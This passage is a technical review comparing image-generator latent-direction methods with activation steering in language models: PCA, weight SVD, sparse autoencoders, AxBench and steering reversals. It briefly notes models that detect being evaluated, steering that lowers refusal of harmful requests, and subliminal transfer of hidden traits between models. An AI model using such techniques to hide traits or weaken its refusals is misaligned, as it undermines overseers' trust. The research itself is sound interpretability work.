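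Mallavarapu and Gu tested the method on 20 prompts with eight people. Before seeing any results, each person listed up to five style controls they wanted for each prompt. They named 3.9 on average, and 245 different ones in total. A discovered axis counted as a match if a text-comparison model scored the similarity between its name and a requested control at 0.65 or higher.

For Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over nine repetitions, 72.8% of the axes matched a request (precision). The axes covered 43.6% of each person's requests, out of a possible 51.7%, since two axes can't satisfy four requests. Qwen2.5-3B also reached about 70% precision, and Llama 3.2 3B did moderately well. DeepSeek-7B-Chat reached only 35.3% precision.

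The raters also read the texts from both ends of each axis and rated how well the name fitted, and 75.6% of their ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5. Agreement was 90.9% when ratings at most one point apart counted as agreeing, and 57.5% when they had to match exactly. The first figure is inflated because most ratings were a 4 or a 5, which always agree under the looser rule.

The matching rule is loose. In a single run, precision fell from 62.5% at the chosen threshold to 35% at a threshold of 0.85, and to 25% when the words had to be identical. Eight people also produce about 31 requests per prompt, so a common word like "formality" is likely to match one of them whether or not the axis is real. Mallavarapu and Gu don't report how well a fixed list of common style words would score.

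The best control is PCA on the texts alone. A separate model converted the same kind of samples into vectors without access to the language model's activations. The resulting axes had a precision of 38.4% and a recall of 21.2%, and mostly described length and shared vocabulary. The 34-point gap between Qwen and this control suggests that Qwen's activations contribute something the text model misses. DeepSeek scored slightly below the control, so its activations may have contributed nothing useful.

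In DeepSeek, the largest components mostly reflected formatting and structure. This is a familiar weakness of PCA, since the factor a person cares about may not account for the most variance. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style lies in smaller components, but they examined only the first two. They also didn't control for length in the activation-based axes, so some of those axes may partly track length.

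The axes were fairly stable. Across the nine repetitions, a matching name reappeared among a prompt's top two components 82.5% of the time. In preliminary tests, however, the axes steered less strongly than vectors from contrasting prompts.

This method uses the same calculation as GANSpace. It draws random samples from the model, applies PCA, and adds the components back. In StyleGAN, however, w comes before the image and determines it, while this method measures activations after the model has written the text, so they partly record which words the random draws selected. The activations also come from the second-to-last layer, only one layer before they become token scores. An axis found there may be largely a preference for certain words, such as "esteemed" over "hey", but Mallavarapu and Gu didn't compare layers.

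The paper cites no work on GANs. It does cite Zou and colleagues and Turner and colleagues, who both cite work on image editing, so an indirect influence is possible, but the paper contains no evidence of one.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) also starts from many continuations of one prompt, but it groups them jointly by meaning and by the model's internal features instead of fitting axes. This revealed kinds of continuation that grouping by either one alone missed. Steering with a group's features had consistent effects.

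### Singular vectors of the weights

SeFa factorizes the matrices that convert w into styles. A transformer also has matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, and the same decomposition applies to each:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term in the singular value decomposition measures how far the input points along the read direction qᵢ, multiplies this by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that amount of the write direction pᵢ to the output. SeFa keeps the read directions because its users edit the input. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the write directions are more useful because a user can add them to the stream directly. Multiplying pᵢ by the unembedding matrix U also gives a list of the tokens it promotes.

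*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) builds on a 2022 finding that these lists often form recognizable groups. In one attention head of GPT-2 Medium, for example, a write direction favours words about fire, and its reverse favours words about ice. The top singular vector is often less interesting because it only separates common tokens from rare ones. When two singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition can mix their directions almost arbitrarily, as PCA does with equal variances.

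Several later papers extend the idea. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats each pair of read and write directions in GPT-2's feedforward layers as a detector and its effect. *Beyond Components* (2025) includes the biases by adding a constant 1 to the input and an extra column to the matrix. SeFa's formula leaves the biases out, so it can give different directions.

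*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) analyzes the attention heads of CLIP, a model of images and text, by factorizing the product of the two matrices through which a head reads and writes information. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves this product unchanged, so the method avoids SeFa's problem with arbitrary scaling.

In StyleGAN, every layer receives the same w, so SeFa can stack the matrices of several layers and find one direction for all of them. Each layer of a transformer receives a different version of the residual stream, and a direction that one layer writes may represent something different in a much later layer. The decomposition is the same as SeFa's, but there is less reason to expect a large singular value to indicate a large change in the final output.

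Manvi and Tajreen tested the write directions by running 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia articles through Gemma 2 2B. For each direction, they measured the share of each layer's squared output length that lies along it, then subtracted the share for a random direction. They compared the singular vectors of the whole matrix with those of separately factorized blocks, typically 512 columns wide.

| Layer | Feedforward, whole matrix | Feedforward, blocks | Attention, whole matrix | Attention, blocks |
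|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.383 |
| 25 (last) | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.146 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single decomposition of the whole matrix summarizes the layer's output poorly. Their numbers don't quite support this, because they appear to be averages over a set of directions. With the default settings, the feedforward matrix has 18 blocks with two directions each, or 36 in all. The 36 directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 1, and their average can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. At layer 12, their average of 0.015 means that together they capture about 54% of the output, which is a lot for 36 directions out of 2,304. The block directions don't have to be perpendicular, and their shares at layer 12 add up to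 4.4, so many of them must nearly coincide, and the same part of the output is counted several times.

In their steering test, which is more informative, they added each write direction to the residual stream and checked whether the token scores changed in the order that U predicts. At the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for feedforward directions and 0.75 for attention directions. In the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07 for feedforward directions. A list of words is therefore a good guide to what a late direction does, but it is nearly useless for an early one, whose effect depends on all the layers above it.

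All 182 matrices passed the tests the paper applied to them, but only the 52 that write to the residual stream were tested for steering. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test, and the program tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. Manvi and Tajreen present their method partly as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations. They cite five works, none on image generation.

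### Vectors trained for a large effect

Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner's method of 2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trains a vector to have a large effect without specifying what the effect should be. In simplified form, if F is the part of the model between an early layer and a later one, training looks for the vector v that solves

maximize E‖F(h + v) − F(h)‖² subject to ‖v‖ = R

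where the average is over the activations h from a set of prompts and R is a fixed length. Without this limit, v could simply grow, as Voynov and Babenko's directions did.

When R is small, F(h + v) − F(h) is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of F. With a single prompt, the best v is then the leading singular vector of J, so the method reduces to the calculation DeepSpectral does for StyleGAN.

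For a larger R they can differ. Suppose that a step of length s changes the later layer by 3s along one direction and by s² along another. At s = 1 the changes are 3 and 1, so the first direction has the larger effect. At s = 5 they are 15 and 25, so the second does. The Jacobian at the starting point doesn't detect the second direction, because the derivative of s² is zero at s = 0. Training can therefore find behaviours that appear only after a large step, but the choice of R affects which ones it finds.

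This method is less similar to Voynov and Babenko's. Both train vectors through a frozen network without labels, but theirs rewards directions that a second network can distinguish, while this one rewards larger changes. Large changes aren't necessarily clean or interesting, so a person still has to read the resulting texts.

A 2026 paper with the same title, by Mack, Nina Panickssery and Turner, trains low-rank adapters, according to Mallavarapu and Gu. An adapter is a small trainable change to the weights, so it can do more than add the same vector everywhere. *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports a related experiment that tests how often an adapter reduces to a single vector. Its author trained 20 adapters on Qwen1.5-14B with a loss based on how much the next-token probabilities change. The difference between the average activations with and without each adapter gave a candidate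 vector. Only five of the 20 adapters corresponded to a vector that was interpretable and could steer the model by itself, so a search restricted to fixed vectors would probably miss some of what adapters can do.

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from a vector, found with Mack and Turner's method, that made a model write code. A search for perpendicular vectors with a similar effect surprisingly found more than 800.

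This can happen even if a single direction in the model controls code writing. Suppose that the tendency to write code is a linear score, and that 800 perpendicular unit vectors each raise it by 1. A unit step in the direction of fastest increase must then raise the score by at least √800, or about 28. Each of the 800 vectors has a cosine of at most 1/28 with that direction, but a long enough step along any of them still has a strong effect. Ren and colleagues had similarly warned that many latent directions in image generators have the same meaning. Making directions perpendicular, as PCA and SeFa do, prevents exact duplicates but doesn't guarantee that each direction has a different effect.

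## How far the comparison with language models holds

StyleGAN's w and a language model's activations have different roles in their networks, which affects how well the methods for finding directions carry over.

### W and the residual stream

Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that many steering studies use, has 42 layers, and its residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces about 15 million numbers, compared with the 512 in w. Anyone steering the model has to choose layers and tokens as well as a direction. They also have to choose texts to supply the activations, whereas GANSpace can sample W at random.

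Images change smoothly with w, so a perceptual distance can measure even tiny edits. Text changes in jumps. A small change to h usually leaves the next word the same, and a slightly larger one may replace it and send the rest of the text elsewhere. The probabilities of the next token do change smoothly, however. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, describe the effect of a small steering vector with the Fisher information matrix

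F = average of JᵀΛJ, with Λ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where J is the Jacobian of the token scores with respect to the vector, p lists the token probabilities, and the average runs over positions in the text. For a small v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½vᵀFv. F therefore does for text what JᵀJ does for images, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions that change the predictions most.

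The matrix Λ makes the effect depend heavily on context. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a given change in their scores counts in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so the same change counts about 25 times as much in the first case. F also covers only one token at a time, with the preceding text held fixed, so it doesn't measure whether a whole answer has become more polite.

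### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A feature here is any property the model represents, such as a text being about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

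For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, which makes the cosine between any two −0.5. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer that sets negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. When features 1 and 2 are both active at that strength, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer recovers both at half strength. Packing features this way works best if they are rarely active together.

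PCA can't find all three of these features, because its directions must be perpendicular and two dimensions allow only two such directions. If one feature is active at a time, and all three are equally common and strong, the variance is the same in every direction. PCA then returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair, and at most one of them matches a feature. The singular vectors of a weight matrix are perpendicular too, so they have the same limit.

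Interference is much weaker in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.017, which leaves room for far more than 3,584 nearly perpendicular features.

Superposition probably matters less for faces than for text, because every face has a pose, an age and a skin tone, whereas most sentences don't involve any given subject, such as baseball. Still, W has more useful directions than dimensions, since each of StyleGAN2's 9,088 style channels depends on a different direction of w and many of them control something recognizable. The style channels therefore provide a ready-made list of candidate directions. A language model's individual neurons are poorer candidates because many respond to several unrelated subjects.

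### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the missing list. It converts an activation x into a much longer vector z and then rebuilds x from it:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z)

so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features. One of theirs for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, of which only about 11 are active at a time. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Together the rows form an overcomplete dictionary, meaning that it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

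A sparsity constraint can help find features that PCA misses. In the two-dimensional example, when only one feature is active, a dictionary with the three true directions can describe the activation with one non-zero coefficient, while a pair of perpendicular directions usually requires two.

Like the non-Gaussian condition in independent component analysis, sparsity is an extra assumption that favors some sets of directions over others, but it doesn't fully determine which set is found. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that the dictionary may not be exhaustive, and they cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

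To steer with a feature, researchers fix its entry in the autoencoder's feature vector z at a high value, rebuild the activation, and add back x − x̂, the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Training uses no labels, so another language model usually names the features to help users understand what each one means.

### Steering compared with prompting

A language model has a competitor to steering that StyleGAN lacks, since users can simply ask for what they want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. Most methods that needed examples got 144 per concept, half of them containing it. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (L). The overall score is the harmonic mean

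3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/L)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept therefore scores nothing.

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
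|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its name | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear classifier is among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Using examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but not steering. Zou and colleagues had warned that a direction that reveals a property may be useless for changing it, which is a reason to distrust any search that never tests its directions by editing.

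AxBench is a harsh test of PCA because, unlike GANSpace, it specifies the concept in advance. It also applies PCA only to texts that contain the concept and subtracts their average first, which removes much of what they have in common. But Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept, so leaving those texts out doesn't explain PCA's low score.

The way the autoencoders' features were named may partly explain their results. The concepts came from automatically generated feature names, which Wu and colleagues say often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes the concepts as too fine-grained.

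Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these names with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users label their own posts. They matched each tag to the features most active on posts with that tag and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, but below prompting. These scores aren't directly comparable with the LoRA reference, because they kept only well-matched features and the tags are simpler concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

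Picking the right features remains difficult. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined coefficients, one kind of score for ranking features. For features with large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. SeFa similarly evaluates a direction by what the network does with it next.

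*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 15 metrics, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. On both sizes of Gemma 2, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. One of the strongest methods raised the concept rating on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but also caused an average normalized loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. Steering does offer finer control, since users can adjust its strength continuously. Both benchmarks use Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, so they don't show how steering compares with prompting on the strongest current models.

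Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presents a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of sparse autoencoders as still too complex to understand without further interpretation, and introduces a method that translates activations into text. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, describes a study of models that notice they are being evaluated, in which the method that worked was taking the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts.

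### Vectors that push the wrong way

Voynov and Babenko required a GAN direction to do the same thing for different codes. Braun tested whether steering vectors do the same thing for different prompts, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set covers one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 next week. The procedure for each behaviour was as follows:

1. Append the answer that shows the behaviour to each of 250 questions, then do the same with the opposite answer.
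2. Record the activations at the answer token in layer 13 of 32, and subtract the second from the first. The average of the 250 differences is the steering vector.
3. Add the vector while the model answers 500 other questions, and measure how far the score of the matching answer rises relative to the other answer.

The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they made the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

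Two geometric properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours were steerable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the 250 individual differences and their mean. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = distance between the group means / √(average variance of the groups)

If the means are 2 units apart, d′ is 4 when both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when both have a standard deviation of 2. Effects were larger and reversals rarer when either property was high.

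Even for the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences agreed only modestly in direction. They were on average about twice as long as their mean, because parts that point in different directions cancel when averaged. For the least steerable behaviours, the ratio was above four. If all the differences for one behaviour have similar lengths, their average cosine with the mean is one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 (60°) for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 (more than 75°) for the least.

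Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. For a given behaviour, the vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever kind was used. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours.

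Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points. The main results are correlations from one model and one steering method, and they may not extend to free-form text.

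LatentCLR rewards a similar kind of directional agreement in GANs, where an edit should change the activations of different latent codes in similar directions. But LatentCLR measures the changes an edit causes, while Braun compares examples before any steering. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in StyleGAN2, where fixed directions tended to do more damage in layers whose local directions varied more.

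Reversals may be more common in language models, but the published GAN results aren't detailed enough to tell. Many are given as the average change in an attribute score, which would hide a direction that makes most faces look older and a few look younger.

### Recovering a vector from text

Chen and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's apparently unrelated output. They tried to recover an unknown steering vector from the text it influenced, which is a harder task than the one Voynov and Babenko set for their reconstructor.

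The teacher is Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 2 9B with a vector added in almost every layer. This vector is trained to make the model name a certain animal, such as a cat. The teacher then generates sequences of numbers that never mention animals. The student is an identical model whose vector starts at zero. Training adjusts only the student's vector so that its output matches the teacher's, and the cosine between the two vectors measures success.

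The amount of data needed depends on what the student is trained on. A few hundred sequences were enough for almost perfect recovery when the student was given the teacher's full probabilities for every token, but recovery remained well short of that even with tens of thousands of sequences when it was given only the tokens the teacher sampled.

The matrix F explains why. If the teacher's vector is Δ, the first training step points along FΔ, which favors directions that strongly affect the number sequences. Further steps gradually correct this. With learning rate η, the fraction recovered after k steps along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ is

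1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

After ten steps, training has recovered 65% of the component along an eigenvector with ηλ = 0.1, but 1% of the component along one with ηλ = 0.001. Full probabilities contain no sampling noise, so training can continue until it recovers the weak directions too. With sampled tokens, recovering those directions also amplifies the sampling noise. For N tokens, the error along each eigenvector eventually approaches 1/(Nλ), which is 100 times larger for the weaker direction in this example.

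Training on sampled tokens therefore has to stop early. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and had risen to 2.756 by step 1,000, on a scale where a student vector of zero has an error of 1. With 8,000 sequences, the best stopping point was step 880. Sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as using new prompts.

Inversion, the search for the w that produces a given image, is a closer StyleGAN counterpart than the reconstructor. It uses far more information, because an image supplies about three million numbers, while a sampled token is one choice from a vocabulary. Path length regularization should help inversion, because if all directions had equal effects, the matrix F would be a multiple of the identity matrix, FΔ would point along Δ, and there would be no weak directions in which to amplify noise.

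These results come from experiments that used small vectors, a student identical to the teacher, and the same layers in both models. Recovering a vector from an unfamiliar model's text would presumably be harder.

### Side effects and long steps

In both kinds of model, changing one property also changes others correlated with it. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a language model toward positive sentiment makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Similarly, when GANSpace's edits make a car sportier, they also put it on an open road. Contrasting prompts can remove correlations that come from the choice of examples, but not an overlap between the directions the model itself uses.

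Moving too far along a direction also damages the output of both kinds of model. StyleGAN faces become distorted, and in AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method. In the earlier layers, the concept itself eventually became weaker too. This is probably because later layers receive activations unlike any from training. In text, the damage can also build up, because each damaged token becomes input for the next.

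Weaker steering can also be risky in conditions unlike those the vectors were trained on. When Yang and colleagues applied vectors trained on English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the answers often still expressed the intended concept but tended to become less fluent and less relevant.

### Shaping the space during training

The mapping network and path length regularization shape W while StyleGAN trains. The steering methods compared here start from a model that has finished its main training, so their nearest equivalents to these two techniques are added afterwards.

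The mapping network's original purpose was to undo the fixed Gaussian distribution of Z. A language model has no such distribution to undo, because it learns its token vectors along with its other weights. Like the mapping network, a sparse autoencoder offers a space whose coordinates are easier to use. But the language model doesn't learn to work from those coordinates, whereas StyleGAN's synthesis network does learn to work from w.

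Chen and colleagues tested a correction similar in purpose to path length regularization. They multiplied the first training step by a damped inverse of F, which reduces the advantage of the strong directions. This brought the step much closer to the teacher's vector for all five animals. But they chose the correction's settings using the known answer, so it isn't yet a practical method.

Braun thinks that testing causes by shaping a model's representations during training is not yet feasible, because nobody can identify a behaviour's true representation. A penalty like StyleGAN2's would avoid that obstacle because it doesn't require anyone to specify a factor. But it could conflict with superposition. In the example with three features, the later layer works because it filters out small overlaps, whereas the penalty would push it to respond equally to every direction.
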